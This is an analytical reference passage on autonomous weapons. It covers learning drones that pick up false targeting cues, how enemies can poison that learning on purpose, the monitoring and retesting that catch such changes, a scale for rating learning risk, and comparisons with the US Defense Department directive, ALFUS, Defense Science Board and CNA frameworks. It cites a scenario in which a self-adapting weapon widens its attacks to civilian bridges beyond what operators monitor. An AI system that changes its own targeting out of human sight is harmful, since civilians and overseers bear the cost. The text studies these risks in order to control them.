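The fourth drone's new variable might begin as a real discovery. In this invented example, the enemy's launchers need electricity, so 90 per cent of them stand beside a certain type of generator truck, compared with 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. The likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, meaning that launchers are 18 times as likely as civilian vehicles to be beside such a truck.

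Suppose the drone's other evidence gives a vehicle a 10 per cent chance of being a launcher, or odds of 1 to 9. A truck beside the vehicle multiplies those odds by 18, which gives 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. The drone then calculates a 67 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher.

Then the enemy moves the trucks to a hospital that has lost its power supply, and 60 per cent of the civilian vehicles in the area now stand beside one. The likelihood ratio falls to 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. The correct odds are now 1.5 to 9, a probability of 14 per cent, but the drone still multiplies the prior odds by 18. The table covers 1,000 vehicles.

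| | Launchers | Civilian vehicles | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Beside a generator truck, before the move | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Beside a generator truck, after the move | 90 | 540 | 14% |

If the drone's instructions allowed it to attack anything it rated above 60 per cent, it would clear 630 vehicles for attack after the move, 540 of them civilian. Even before the move, a third of the vehicles it cleared would have been civilian, so a commander would have good reason to set the threshold much higher.

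The 14 per cent figure is correct only if launchers still stand beside generator trucks as often as before. If the hospital has taken most of the trucks and only 5 per cent of launchers still have one beside them, the true figure is below 1 per cent.

The truck was only a proxy for a launcher. A vehicle does not become a lawful target by being next to a generator, and the drone has no model of why launchers need electricity or who else might need it. An engineer adding the truck to the list might have asked what would happen if a hospital needed one.

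### How a drone teaches itself something false

A system needs feedback to learn, and good feedback is scarce in flight. An operator can confirm each sighting, but a jammer can cut the link. The drone can also learn from its own strikes, for example by treating a large secondary explosion as proof of a missile, but it then gets feedback only on vehicles it has attacked. That feedback can be wrong, because a fuel lorry may also explode.

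The worst arrangement is a drone that learns from its own classifications. Suppose 100 vehicles are near the hospital, 10 of them launchers, in the same proportions as before. Nine launchers and 54 civilian vehicles stand beside generator trucks. The drone labels all 63 as launchers and the other 37 vehicles as civilian, then uses those labels to update its statistics. Its records now show every launcher beside a truck and no civilian vehicle beside one, so the rule appears perfect even though 54 of the 63 vehicles labeled as launchers are civilian.

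Coincidence is another source of false variables, particularly early in a mission. Suppose a drone has seen six launchers and six civilian vehicles, and that an irrelevant feature, such as a puddle, has an even chance of appearing beside any vehicle. The chance that it appears beside all six launchers and none of the civilian vehicles is 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096. If a network can respond to 10,000 such features, two or three of them will, on average, separate the groups perfectly by luck. With 20 vehicles in each group, there would be practically no such coincidences. A designer could therefore require a minimum number of sightings before a new variable counts. This requirement would not have helped with the generator trucks, where the pattern was real but later stopped.

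An enemy can also teach the drone on purpose. If parked generators attract attacks, the enemy can put them beside decoys to make the drone waste munitions, or move them away from the launchers.

### Shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs

There is little direct evidence about weapons that learn in use, because few systems of any kind do so. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) explains that developers normally train a model, fix its parameters and only then deploy it. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr were not aware of any deployed system that learns continually. Continual learning still has many unsolved problems. One of the best known is forgetting, which happens because the parameters that change to fit new examples were also used for the old ones. A drone that spends a month over desert may therefore get worse at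 recognising vehicles in woodland. These problems don't rule out the fifth drone, whose parameters stay fixed while its notes accumulate.

Frozen models show how a learner picks up a shortcut, a feature that gave the right answer in training for the wrong reason. In one of Stadelmann and colleagues' examples, a user tells a language model that a surgeon, who is the boy's father, cannot operate on the boy because the boy is his son. The user then asks what the surgeon is to the boy, and the model's answer is "his mother". That is the correct answer to a similar riddle that is common on the web, and the model had learned to associate it with anything resembling the riddle. The output also included an explanation that the puzzle relies on the assumption that surgeons are men. This was a civilian demonstration with a single question, so it gives no error rate, and newer models may well answer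 correctly. The confident explanation matters for weapons because an officer who asked such a model to justify a target might get an equally fluent answer.

The American exercise in which Marines hid from a surveillance system under cardboard boxes is a military example of failure on unfamiliar inputs.

Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate the cause with a curve fitted to eleven points that lie roughly on a parabola. The curve follows the parabola well where the points are close together and departs from it across a wide gap, but it gives a value for every input. A classifier likewise gives an answer for an object unlike anything in its training data, with no built-in signal that the answer is a guess.

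Engineers can add such a signal by training several models and checking whether they disagree, by adjusting a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, or by having it flag unfamiliar inputs for a person. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that existing systems often lack these techniques, which often need considerable computing power and expertise, and that a model can still be confident when it is wrong.

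A detector for unfamiliar images would probably miss the generator-truck error. The drone has encountered such trucks many times, and civilian vehicles too, so no single image would look unusual. But the two now appear together more often. About 14 per cent of all vehicles stood beside a truck before the move, and 63 per cent did afterwards. A monitor using the earlier rate would predict that about three of the first 20 vehicles near the hospital would be beside trucks, but it would count about 13. It could therefore raise an alarm without identifying which vehicles were launchers.

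The response to the alarm matters as much as the alarm, because the arrival of a large force of launchers would produce the same count. A drone that still treated its rule as reliable would estimate that launchers made up 68 per cent of all vehicles in the area, up from 10, because that share best explains the 63 per cent. It would then rate each vehicle beside a truck as 97 per cent likely to be a launcher. An adaptive system can thus become more confident in response to evidence that its rule has failed. The safer response is to stop using the variable and ask a person.

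### Four conditions for the risk

The risk from a learned variable is greatest when four conditions hold together:

1. The system can represent the new variable.
2. The variable affects the use of force.
3. People cannot see it.
4. People cannot correct it in time.

Designers can remove the first condition by limiting the system to variables that people chose, as with the third drone. Partial restrictions are less reliable. If engineers crop every image to the vehicle itself, the drone can no longer learn about trucks parked alongside, but it can still form other variables, such as learning to treat a tarpaulin or a patch of mud as a sign of a launcher.

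A drone that learns how its battery behaves in the cold can form any number of new variables without meeting the second condition, provided nothing from the battery software reaches the weapon. But a variable used only to decide where the drone flies can still influence whom people attack, even if they choose every target from its pictures. If the drone searches near generator trucks, for example, they will see mostly vehicles near those trucks.

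Whether people can see a new variable depends partly on its form. The fifth drone's note is in ordinary language, so an officer can read it, although thousands of notes would be harder to review. A variable inside a neural network has no name, but engineers can find it without suspecting it beforehand, by covering one part of an image at a time and watching the output. In the invented example, covering the generator truck would drop the drone's estimate from 67 per cent to about 1 per cent, because a launcher without a truck is rare.

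This partly answers a concern about learning systems. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) warns that self-adaptive weapons may change their parameters beyond what operators can monitor, and that people cannot measure what they do not know to measure. It supports the warning with invented scenarios. In one, a weapon learns to prioritize the enemy's supply network and gradually extends its attacks to civilian bridges and power plants. Covering parts of an image would not reveal this change, because the category of target itself has expanded. People would have to compare the weapon's whole list of proposed targets with its original list.

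The fourth condition is that a person must notice an unwanted change and reverse it before it affects the use of force. The person need not know which variable caused the change. Suppose analysts examine ten vehicles that the drone has rated at 67 per cent. If the drone's rule still holds, about seven should be launchers, and the chance of finding three or fewer is only 2 per cent. After the move to the hospital, that chance is 96 per cent. Restoring the tested version whenever three or fewer of the ten are launchers would therefore usually catch this change and rarely give a false alarm.

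It works only if the analysts look at the vehicles before the drone attacks them. If they identify the vehicles from the wreckage, on average eight or nine of the ten will have been civilian by the time the alarm sounds. Correcting the system in time therefore requires a delay between learning and acting. This delay is easy to arrange for a reconnaissance drone but impossible for a ship's gun that must fire within seconds, which is a good reason to keep such a gun from learning at all.

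Repeated learning also makes it more likely that a good review process will miss a harmful change. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a civilian inspection system that is right about 95 per cent of images but has to examine up to 30 images of each item. It makes at least one error on 78.5 per cent of the items that need 30 images. A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of harmful learned changes would likewise have a 78.5 per cent chance of missing at least one in 30, assuming that the reviewer's mistakes are independent.

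### Rating learning

The following scale is based on the four conditions and is also this reference's own proposal. If a system that rates 4 loses one condition, its rating drops to a level that depends on which condition it lost.

| Rating | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing the system learns in use can affect the use of force. | Phalanx and Harpy with fixed software; a frozen model; a landmine |
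| 1 | The system can only re-weight variables that people chose, within a range they have tested. | The toy gun with limits on *a* and *b* |
| 2 | The system can form new variables, but people can reverse each change before it affects the use of force. | A drone whose new rules wait for human approval |
| 3 | New variables can affect the use of force before anyone can correct them, but people can see them. | An agent that acts on its notes at once while an officer reads them |
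| 4 | All four conditions hold. | The learning drone |

If more than one condition is missing, the lowest of the applicable ratings applies. The gap between 2 and 3 reflects a judgement that the ability to stop a change matters more than the ability to watch it. An officer who reads the note about generator trucks ten seconds after the strike learns why the drone attacked, which can help protect other hospitals but comes too late to prevent this strike.

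A frozen model rates 0 for learning, even if nobody understands its features, because it is still the model that engineers tested. The rating doesn't measure accuracy. A model that relies on a bad shortcut will repeat its error on every flight until people revise it, and it may be far more dangerous than a system that learns carefully over ground where conditions change every week.

### Whether adaptability belongs in the definition

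The dispute over including learning in definitions of autonomous weapons is about which weapons a treaty or ban would cover. Taddeo and Blanchard list four essential aspects of these weapons: autonomy, adapting capabilities, human control and purpose of use. Under their definition, a weapon must be able to change its own internal states to reach a goal, and it may also be able to change its "transition rules".

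Changing internal states is very different from changing the rules for moving between them. A ship's gun changes its internal state when it goes from searching to tracking, or when it updates its estimate of a missile's position. Its transition rules determine when it moves between states, such as from tracking to firing. Almost any weapon with a computer changes its states, but one that changed its transition rules could learn to fire in circumstances where it previously would have waited.

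China's 2018 paper for the talks in Geneva listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth was "evolution", meaning that the device learns by itself from its surroundings and gains abilities beyond what people expected. The others were lethality, a complete absence of human control, no way to stop the device once it has started, and indiscriminate effect. If a weapon needs all five to qualify, the learning drone would fall outside the category if it had an off switch. Taddeo and Blanchard object that China's narrow focus on full autonomy leaves less autonomous weapons unaddressed. A Chinese military definition from 2011 did not mention evolution.

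France expected in 2016 that such weapons "would most likely possess self-learning capabilities". The weapon could then select targets independently of its programmers' criteria, and France concluded that it would be unpredictable. The expert group in Geneva discussed self-learning in 2018 and listed self-adaptation among possible characteristics in 2019. The definition it agreed in 2026, which Lundgren and Wood quote, refers to identifying, selecting and engaging targets but does not mention learning.

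Lundgren and Wood, in their draft of November 2026, think a general definition should leave out live learning. They object that including it would settle the legal question in advance, because they think a weapon that rewrites itself in use could satisfy neither of two rules in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. One requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law, and the other prohibits attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard later used the definition in criticisms of autonomous weapons that depend on such learning.

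The objection is strong against definitions like China's but goes too far against Taddeo and Blanchard's. Lundgren and Wood treat the ability to change internal states as more demanding than live learning and as illegal in itself. That would outlaw Phalanx if "state" has its ordinary engineering meaning. They are also too quick to treat all live learning as untestable, since engineers can test a simple re-weighting system over its whole range. They are probably right about systems that form new variables without limits.

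The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Lundgren and Wood accept learning as an addition to a refined definition. They think it would help identify weapons that are probably illegal and worth banning in advance. A negotiator who wants that ban could define autonomous weapons broadly and prohibit those that rate 3 or 4 for learning. A weapon without learning would still count as autonomous, so its maker could not escape other rules by stopping the model from learning.

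### Freezing the model during missions

Miller suggests limits for a weapon that learns, including a ban on learning during a mission. Miller considers the weapon's unpredictability "perhaps low" in that case.

Freezing the model does prevent a weapon's rules from changing during flight, so a commander who knows how it behaved in tests has some basis for predicting what it will do. It also keeps a group of drones alike. If 100 drones each learned in flight, they would be 100 different weapons by evening, and tests of one would reveal little about the others.

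But the restriction does not cover learning between missions. Suppose the drone lands each evening, retrains itself overnight on the day's recordings and flies again in the morning. Although it never learns in flight, it can still add the generator truck to its model on Tuesday night, and that variable can affect an attack on Wednesday without anyone having seen the change. If each night brought an independent 2 per cent chance of adding a false variable, the chance of at least one in 30 nights would be 45 per cent. If a fleet pooled its recordings, the same false variable would spread to every drone by morning.

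The word "mission" is also imprecise, since a drone that lands for two minutes to change its battery has arguably ended one mission and begun another. A freeze has to cover more than parameters, because the fifth drone could keep its parameters fixed and still write new notes all day.

Freezing is therefore not enough by itself, though it does give people a fixed version to test, which continuous learning never does. If a person with the power to reject the night's changes tests and approves them before they go into service, the drone rates 2. If the drone installs them automatically, it still rates 4, whether or not it learns in the air, because the rating has to cover the whole period between human revisions.

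The freeze on learning is a disadvantage on long missions. An undersea vehicle that spends half a year under the ice, for example, could not adapt to conditions there. Its owners might let it learn about currents and sensor faults while keeping its target-identification software frozen, which would preserve a rating of 0 if that software were properly separated from the parts that learn.

### Retesting a system that has changed itself

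A retest can easily miss the new variable it is supposed to catch. If engineers check the drone's new model against last week's recordings, using generator trucks as a cue will appear to improve the model, because launchers stood beside such trucks last week. The error appears only in scenes where the trucks serve someone other than a launcher crew. The test set therefore needs older recordings, recordings from other regions, and altered images, such as ones in which engineers have moved the trucks next to buses and ambulances.

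One method that takes little work is to run the new model beside the approved one for a time, with only the approved model able to influence an attack. People then examine the cases where the two disagree. Before the move, the approved model would put all 1,000 vehicles in the example at 10 per cent, while the new one would raise 135 of them to 67 per cent. An analyst who reviewed those 135 would soon notice a generator truck in every picture.

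American policy has rules for modified weapons, but they do not mention learning in use. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those in the earlier approval and put it outside that approval's scope. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, calls this addition particularly consequential in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), his annotated copy of the text.

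After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change, however small, must be appropriately tested to confirm that it has not weakened critical safety features. Each new or revised operating state needs its own tests, and a change to the "state transition matrix", the table of rules for moving between states, may require retesting the whole system. The directive separates states from transition rules much as Taddeo and Blanchard do. Before fielding the weapon, officials must also verify that people can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data and use.

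The directive's text can be read in two ways when a weapon changes by learning. On the stricter reading, a learned variable is a "further change" and needs testing. This would in practice forbid any weapon that acts on new variables seconds after forming them, because there would be no time to test them. On the looser reading, officials approved the weapon together with its ability to learn, so their approval covers whatever it learns. A manufacturer could argue for this reading by pointing out that the generator-truck drone still has the same learning algorithm, mission and intended targets.

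The stricter reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a change can weaken a safety feature no matter who or what made it. It also fits the requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit and explain the technology. But the word "substantially" is open to interpretation, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so its rules would not apply directly to an unarmed drone that learned about generator trucks and passed targets to others. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to software that selects targets and directs other machines, which would close much of that gap.

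Readers relying on the 2023 wording may need to check for a later version. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 text as the most recent update. On 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required another update within 90 days, by 3 September, and yearly reviews after that. On 24 July Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, was still calling for the definitions to be updated.

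The memorandum gives some idea of what a revision should contain. It says AI systems should be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That addresses the third and fourth conditions fairly directly. The memorandum is also meant to prevent any company or adversary from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because this protection names only companies and adversaries, it does not clearly cover a weapon that modifies itself. One sentence in a revised directive could remove the doubt by treating any learned change that can affect target selection as a modification that people must test before the weapon acts on it.

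## Putting the four ratings together

With the ratings in the order function, time, environment, learning, the Phalanx gun on the open sea has the profile (3, 1, 1, 0) and the learning drone over inhabited ground has (4, 0, 4, 4). Adding up the ratings is not a sound way to compare the two systems, because the four dimensions are partly connected and a low rating on one does not make up for a high rating on another. The drone's total of 12 and the gun's total of 5 therefore do not mean that the drone is more than twice as autonomous.

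### Are the dimensions independent?

Any one rating can change while the other three stay the same. Suppose an army uses two Harpys over the same empty, monitored desert. Technicians revise all of one weapon's targeting software every week and have not touched the other's for two years. Their profiles are (3, 0, 2, 0) and (3, 4, 2, 0), which differ only in the time rating. Switching Phalanx from automatic fire to crew approval of each shot changes only its function rating, from 3 to 2. Sailing the ship to a busy coast changes only the environment rating, and switching off the learning drone's ability to learn changes only the learning rating.

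These cases show that the four dimensions are distinct, but not that every combination of ratings is possible. A system rated 0 for function has no automated function that can affect an attack, so nothing it learns can affect one either, and its learning rating must also be 0. Five levels on each of four scales give 5^4 = 625 profiles, and this rule excludes 100 of them.

A change in function can also raise the environment rating. If a drone's navigation software becomes able to redraw the boundary that keeps it out of a town, the drone's function rating rises from 3 to 4. The boundary also no longer counts as a limit on where the drone can operate, so the drone gets the town's environment rating.

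Other links are causal. A vehicle that goes six months without an update will meet more changes in its surroundings than one that goes a day. If people cannot list the variables that matter, designers have a reason to let the machine look for them, especially when the next update is far off. Where the machine operates can also lengthen the wait. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) observed that the sea puts physical limits on communication that technology cannot overcome, "essentially mandating greater autonomy".

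Such links affect any estimate of risk based on the ratings. Suppose 20 per cent of a fleet's missions run on outdated software and 20 per cent take place in crowded areas. If the two were unrelated, 4 per cent of missions would involve both, but if they always occurred together, 20 per cent would.

By contrast, Sartor and Omicini (2016), in *The Autonomy of Technological Systems and Responsibilities for their Use*, call their own three dimensions of autonomy orthogonal. These are independence, cognitive skills and cognitive architecture, the last of which includes adaptiveness. The paper begins with three rival meanings of autonomy. The Defense Science Board and the roboticist George Bekey call a system autonomous if it can keep working without outside direction. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, take autonomy to mean the capacity to learn whatever is needed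 to make up for missing or wrong knowledge. For Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, an autonomous system interprets its surroundings through its own internal states instead of merely reacting to them.

They call the dimensions "orthogonal", meaning that one system can have very different levels of autonomy on each. For example, a landmine is highly independent with practically no cognitive skills, while a chess program is highly skilled but does nothing until someone starts a game.

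This is a weak form of independence. Height and weight are orthogonal in the same sense, because a short person can be heavy, yet tall people still tend to weigh more. Apart from the excluded combinations, the argument applies to the four dimensions here, and it is a good reason to record the ratings separately but not to treat the risks as unrelated.

Huang, Messina and Albus (2007) were more cautious about the three axes of their NIST framework. In *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, they report that workshop participants found the axes "might not be totally independent". An environment matters only in relation to a mission, so the group considered merging the two into one axis, though most members preferred to keep them apart. They also could not agree on whether a mission's complexity depends on how much of it people carry out.

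### Why a total score misleads

The profile (2, 2, 2, 2) could describe a drone that searches an empty, watched desert. Its operator decides on every target, its owners revise its software every three months, and any rule it learns waits for human approval. The profile (4, 0, 0, 4) could describe the learning drone on a large test range that contains only painted target boards. Engineers revise its software every evening, and its battery is too small for it to leave the range.

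| Rule | Supervised drone (2, 2, 2, 2) | Drone on the test range (4, 0, 0, 4) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Maximum | 2 | 4 | Drone on the test range |
| Product | 16 | 0 | Supervised drone |

Each rule suits a different question. The product gives an officer a sensible answer about whether the drone on the test range could hurt a bystander today, because there are no bystanders there. The maximum is more useful for deciding whether to let the same drone leave the range, because it draws attention to the missing walls and the unchecked learning.

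Ranking drones by their mean rating also depends on how the levels are numbered. Because the scales are ordinal, other numbers in the same order would be equally valid. If the five levels were numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, the drone on the test range would have the higher mean, 2.5 against 2. If they were numbered 0, 1, 3, 4 and 5, the supervised drone would have the higher mean, 3 against 2.5.

The product fails badly on weapons that do not learn, because a learning rating of 0 makes the whole product 0. A landmine in a farm track, with the profile (3, 4, 3, 0), scores 0, the same as an unarmed survey vehicle. Starting each scale at 1 removes the zeros, but the landmine then scores 80 and the supervised drone 81. The maximum avoids this result but gives the same score, 3, to Phalanx in automatic mode and an unarmed undersea vehicle that goes half a year without an update.

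Huang and colleagues faced the same choice with ALFUS, which scores each axis from 0 to 10. They asked whether a designer could trade one axis against another, and gave three combinations that each add up to 15: (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6). They left open whether the sum meant anything, but the group generally thought a single index was too simple.

They did use weighted averages within each axis, though they recognised that an average can be wrong there too. A vehicle that plans its tactics well but perceives its surroundings poorly cannot carry out its plans, so the lower score should count. Using the lowest score is cautious when high numbers mean more capability, but if they mean less human constraint, it is cautious to use the highest.

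Even a weighted average can exceed the scale's maximum if the total is divided by the number of scores instead of the sum of the weights. In the example that Huang and colleagues give for a software tool, a subtask scores 6 with a weight of 1 and 8 with a weight of 1.2. The tool adds 6 and 9.6 and divides by 2, which gives 7.8. Dividing by the sum of the weights, 2.2, would give about 7.1. With the same weights, the tool's method would turn two scores of 10 into 11 on a scale that ends at 10.

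If one system rates at least as high as another on every dimension and higher on at least one, any reasonable formula for combining the ratings would rank it as less constrained by people. Harpy with an old radar list, at (3, 4, 2, 0), ranks above Phalanx, at (3, 1, 1, 0), in this way. But most pairs cannot be ordered without a formula. For two profiles picked at random from all 625, the chance that the first is at least as high on a given dimension is 15 in 25, so the chance that it is at least as high on all four is 0.6^4, or about 13 per cent. After allowing for the reverse case and for identical profiles, only about 26 per cent of pairs can be compared this way. The share would be higher among real systems if their ratings tend to rise together.

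The main drawback of keeping a profile is that most pairs of systems cannot be ranked. A procurement office cannot sort 50 drones by it, and a minister cannot quote it in a speech. But the profile shows people what to fix. For the drone on the test range, the remedy is to build walls between its functions and require approval before new rules take effect. People could not identify that remedy from a total of 8, and they could lower the total by improving the wrong part. For example, if engineers had been revising the drone's software only once a year, switching to weekly revisions would cut its total from 11 to 8 without changing the walls or the learning.

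To make a decision, an office can set a limit for each rating or forbid particular combinations, such as 3 or more for both function and learning. Someone would have to choose and defend these limits. A weighted total requires the same choices, but the weights make them harder to see.

### The four example systems

The table gives a main rating for each system in the conditions described so far. The range in brackets allows for other plausible conditions and for gaps in the evidence.

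| System | Function | Time | Environment | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode, open sea | 3 (2–3) | 1 (1–4) | 1 (1–3) | 0 |
| Harpy, two-year-old radar list, watched desert | 3 (3–4) | 4 (0–4) | 2 (2–3) | 0 |
| Undersea survey vehicle, half a year under the ice | 0 (0–1) | 3 (1–3) | 0 (0–1) | 0 |
| Learning drone, inhabited ground | 4 | 0 (0–4) | 4 (2–4) | 4 |

The evidence for Phalanx's ratings is strongest on function, because published descriptions agree on what it does in automatic mode. Its environment rating is also fairly reliable, as long as the ship stays away from air routes.

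The time rating is much weaker, because it assumes that technicians revise the gun's software between patrols of a few weeks. If a navy revised the software only during a refit every few years, its guns would rate 4. The learning rating rests on indirect evidence, since Stadelmann and colleagues knew of no deployed system of any kind that learns continually. Saxon (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* that navies have arguably used autonomous weapons such as Phalanx for decades, depending on how one interprets the technical specifications. A rater outside the navy faces the same problem of interpretation with all four ratings.

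Harpy's function rating is less certain. To rule out a 4, a rater would need design documents showing that the weapon's own software cannot alter the search area. The time rating could be anything from 0 to 4. A new radar list alone would not lower it, because the rating also depends on the software that matches signals against the list. The environment rating is 3 over a port.

The undersea vehicle represents a class of machines, so much of its range reflects differences between them. The Defense Science Board reported in 2012 that such vehicles collected data for people to process after recovery, which supports a 0 for function, though the US Navy already wanted them to process the data on board. A vehicle that now recognised submarines and reported them to people on shore would rate 1 for function, and an armed submarine hunter would need a separate profile. Some vehicles return after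 a few weeks, which explains the lower end of the time range. The environment rating might be 1 under unmapped ice.

The learning drone is hypothetical, so its function and learning ratings follow from its description, and its time rating follows from the assumption of daily revisions. Its environment rating would drop to 2 if it flew over an empty, watched desert and something other than its own software kept it there.

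The two real weapons have their widest ranges in the time column. Anyone with a maintenance log could settle those ratings in minutes, but public evidence doesn't show whether Phalanx or Harpy runs older software.

### After a software change or a move

A software change can affect ratings that seem unrelated to it. Suppose the undersea vehicle, rated (0, 3, 0, 0), learns to correct for faults in its microphones. This does not count towards its learning rating because nothing it hears can affect an attack. Its owners then install a program that recognises submarines by sound and sends their positions to a launcher on the seabed, which fires a torpedo automatically.

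The function rating rises from 0 to 3. The environment rating also rises, because the vehicle now has a different task in the same water. People can name the variables that matter, such as whether a submarine belongs to an ally, but a microphone may not be able to measure them, so the environment rating is 3. It would be 2 if the owners could keep every other submarine out of the area and confirm that they had.

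The learning rating changes too, from 0 to 4, although the learning software is unchanged. The microphone corrections now alter the sound that the recognition program receives. If a correction removes the hum that distinguishes an ally's engine, the vehicle has in effect learned to ignore that hum when it attacks. The rating is 4 because nobody can see or reverse the change while the vehicle is under the ice.

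The vehicle's profile is now (3, 3, 3, 4). An engineer who reviewed only the new program would miss the last of these changes. If the recognition program received the uncorrected sound instead, the profile would be (3, 3, 3, 0), but the program might mistake a faulty microphone for a submarine. The time rating stays at 3 in either case, because installing one update does not shorten the wait for the next.

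When a ship carrying Phalanx sails from the open sea to a harbour beside an airport, the gun stays the same and only its environment rating rises. The rating rises to 3 if the gun assesses aircraft by speed and heading alone, or to 2 if the crew has a live feed of civilian flights and checks that the feed is working.

The captain can respond by requiring the crew to approve each shot. Without the feed, the profile has then gone from (3, 1, 1, 0) to (3, 1, 3, 0) to (2, 1, 3, 0). Requiring approval lowers the function rating, but the harbour is just as complex. Whether the lower function rating makes up for the higher environment rating depends on whether the crew can tell an airliner from an attacker in the time available, which cannot be calculated from the four ratings.

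### ALFUS

Published schemes use two to thirteen dimensions. Alwardt and Krüger tried both two- and three-dimensional classifications in their paper for the Hamburg research group IFAR. SIPRI also described autonomy as a three-dimensional concept in an early working paper.

ALFUS, the most elaborate of the three-dimensional schemes, came out of 17 workshops that began in 2003. It rates an unmanned system's capabilities on three axes: the complexity of its missions, the complexity of its environment, and its independence from humans. An evaluator splits a mission into tasks and subtasks, scores each of the smallest subtasks on a set of measures, and combines the scores step by step until the whole mission has a score on each axis.

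The measures of human independence include the share of the mission during which people intervene, the share of the plan that they write, and their workload. As a guide, a system rates about 1 if people interact with it 66 to 95 per cent of the time, about 4 for 36 to 65 per cent, and about 7 for 6 to 35 per cent. A 10 means human interaction is close to zero.

Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain the other two axes. It runs a wash without human help, but few people would call it highly autonomous, because its task and surroundings are simple. They also report that a common question from the workshops was whether an ant has the same level of autonomy as a robot if both are fully independent. They tentatively answered that the number might be the same, but in a completely different context.

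A high score in ALFUS is usually an achievement, but a high rating in an autonomy profile is a reason to look more closely. The undersea survey vehicle would score near 10 for human independence in ALFUS because nobody contacts it for months. Its function rating in the profile is 0 because nothing it does alone can reach a weapon. The two numbers measure different things, and someone buying a survey vehicle would rightly care more about the first. Even where capability is the concern, high levels of autonomy are not necessarily desirable for many tasks, according to a chapter by Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez in *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume edited by Williams and Scharre.

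Unlike the four ratings, ALFUS considers how well machines work together, how much work they create for their operators, and how well they withstand jamming and lost connections. But the group had not decided whether to include learning in its definition of autonomy, and the three axes do not include the age of the software. ALFUS also excludes missiles, rockets and artillery but includes "unattended munitions", so it is unclear whether Harpy would qualify.

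### The Defense Science Board's framework

The Defense Science Board objected to defining levels of autonomy at all, and did not propose a better set. Most of the military's levels were based on work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who wanted a vocabulary for how a person and a machine share work at a given moment. Planners had turned this vocabulary into a scale for developers to move up. But a mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and the way people and computers divide each one can change from minute to minute.

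The ladder also caused practical problems, according to the board. Developers concentrated on what the computer could do and neglected the displays and tools that people needed to work with it. The resulting systems worked poorly in unexpected situations, and the armed forces had to add staff to compensate.

The board proposed that designers examine a system from three angles:

- **Cognitive echelon.** Who uses the autonomy? A pilot may need help with steering, a team leader with planning, and a mission commander with assigning dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets.
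- **Mission timeline.** When is it useful? Software may plan the route before take-off, watch for failures during the flight, and sort the data afterwards.
- **Trade-offs between human and machine.** What might get worse as the machine does more?

The third angle covers five trade-offs that designers weigh: the best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones, efficiency against thoroughness, central control against distributed control, local views against global ones, and short-term goals against long-term ones. The board found an example of the first in American drone operations. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air for reconnaissance, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. It was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol.

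An autonomy profile would show nothing about those 170 people. It also does not record the rank of the person the software helps, although a planning error at headquarters can misdirect many more weapons than an error in one aircraft. The board's framework is better for such questions, but it produces no ratings, so two offices could both apply it carefully and have no simple way to compare their results.

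The board's objection to levels also applies partly to the four ratings. A single function rating for Phalanx would be misleading because the crew can change its mode in the middle of an engagement. Rating each mode separately solves this but would be unwieldy for a machine with 50 modes. However, the board goes too far when it tells commanders that people supervise all systems to some degree. It was writing about unmanned vehicles, and the statement is false of a buried landmine. A commander needs to know how long a system operates without supervision more than most other things about it.

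### CNA's thirteen dimensions

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021) took a much broader approach in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, a study for CNA, an American research centre that works for the US Navy. They extracted 565 "risk elements", each written as a question, from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons, then grouped the questions into 13 dimensions. The last column of the table is a judgement about which of the four ratings comes closest.

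| CNA dimension | What it is meant to ensure | Closest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Standard semantics and concepts | Everyone uses the same terms | None |
| Continuity of legal accountability | A human is legally accountable at all times | None |
| Degree of autonomy | People can adjust it as conditions and risks change | Function |
| Necessity of autonomy | The military advantage justifies the added risk | None |
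| Command and control | People keep control, and the system can prevent unintended effects | Function, in part |
| Protected persons and objects | The system can identify them and does not intentionally harm them unlawfully | Environment |
| Pre-operational audit logs | Records show where data, software and hardware came from | None |
| Operational audit logs | Records show what the system did and why | Learning, in part |
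| Human-machine teaming | People exercise judgement, especially over force | Function |
| Test and evaluation adequacy | Tests represent the real surroundings as fully as practicable | Environment, in part |
| Training and education | Developers and users understand the system | None |
| Mission duration and geographic extent | Length and area do not invalidate earlier risk assessments | Time and environment |
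| Civil and natural rights | Systems other than lethal weapons respect rights and limit bias | None |

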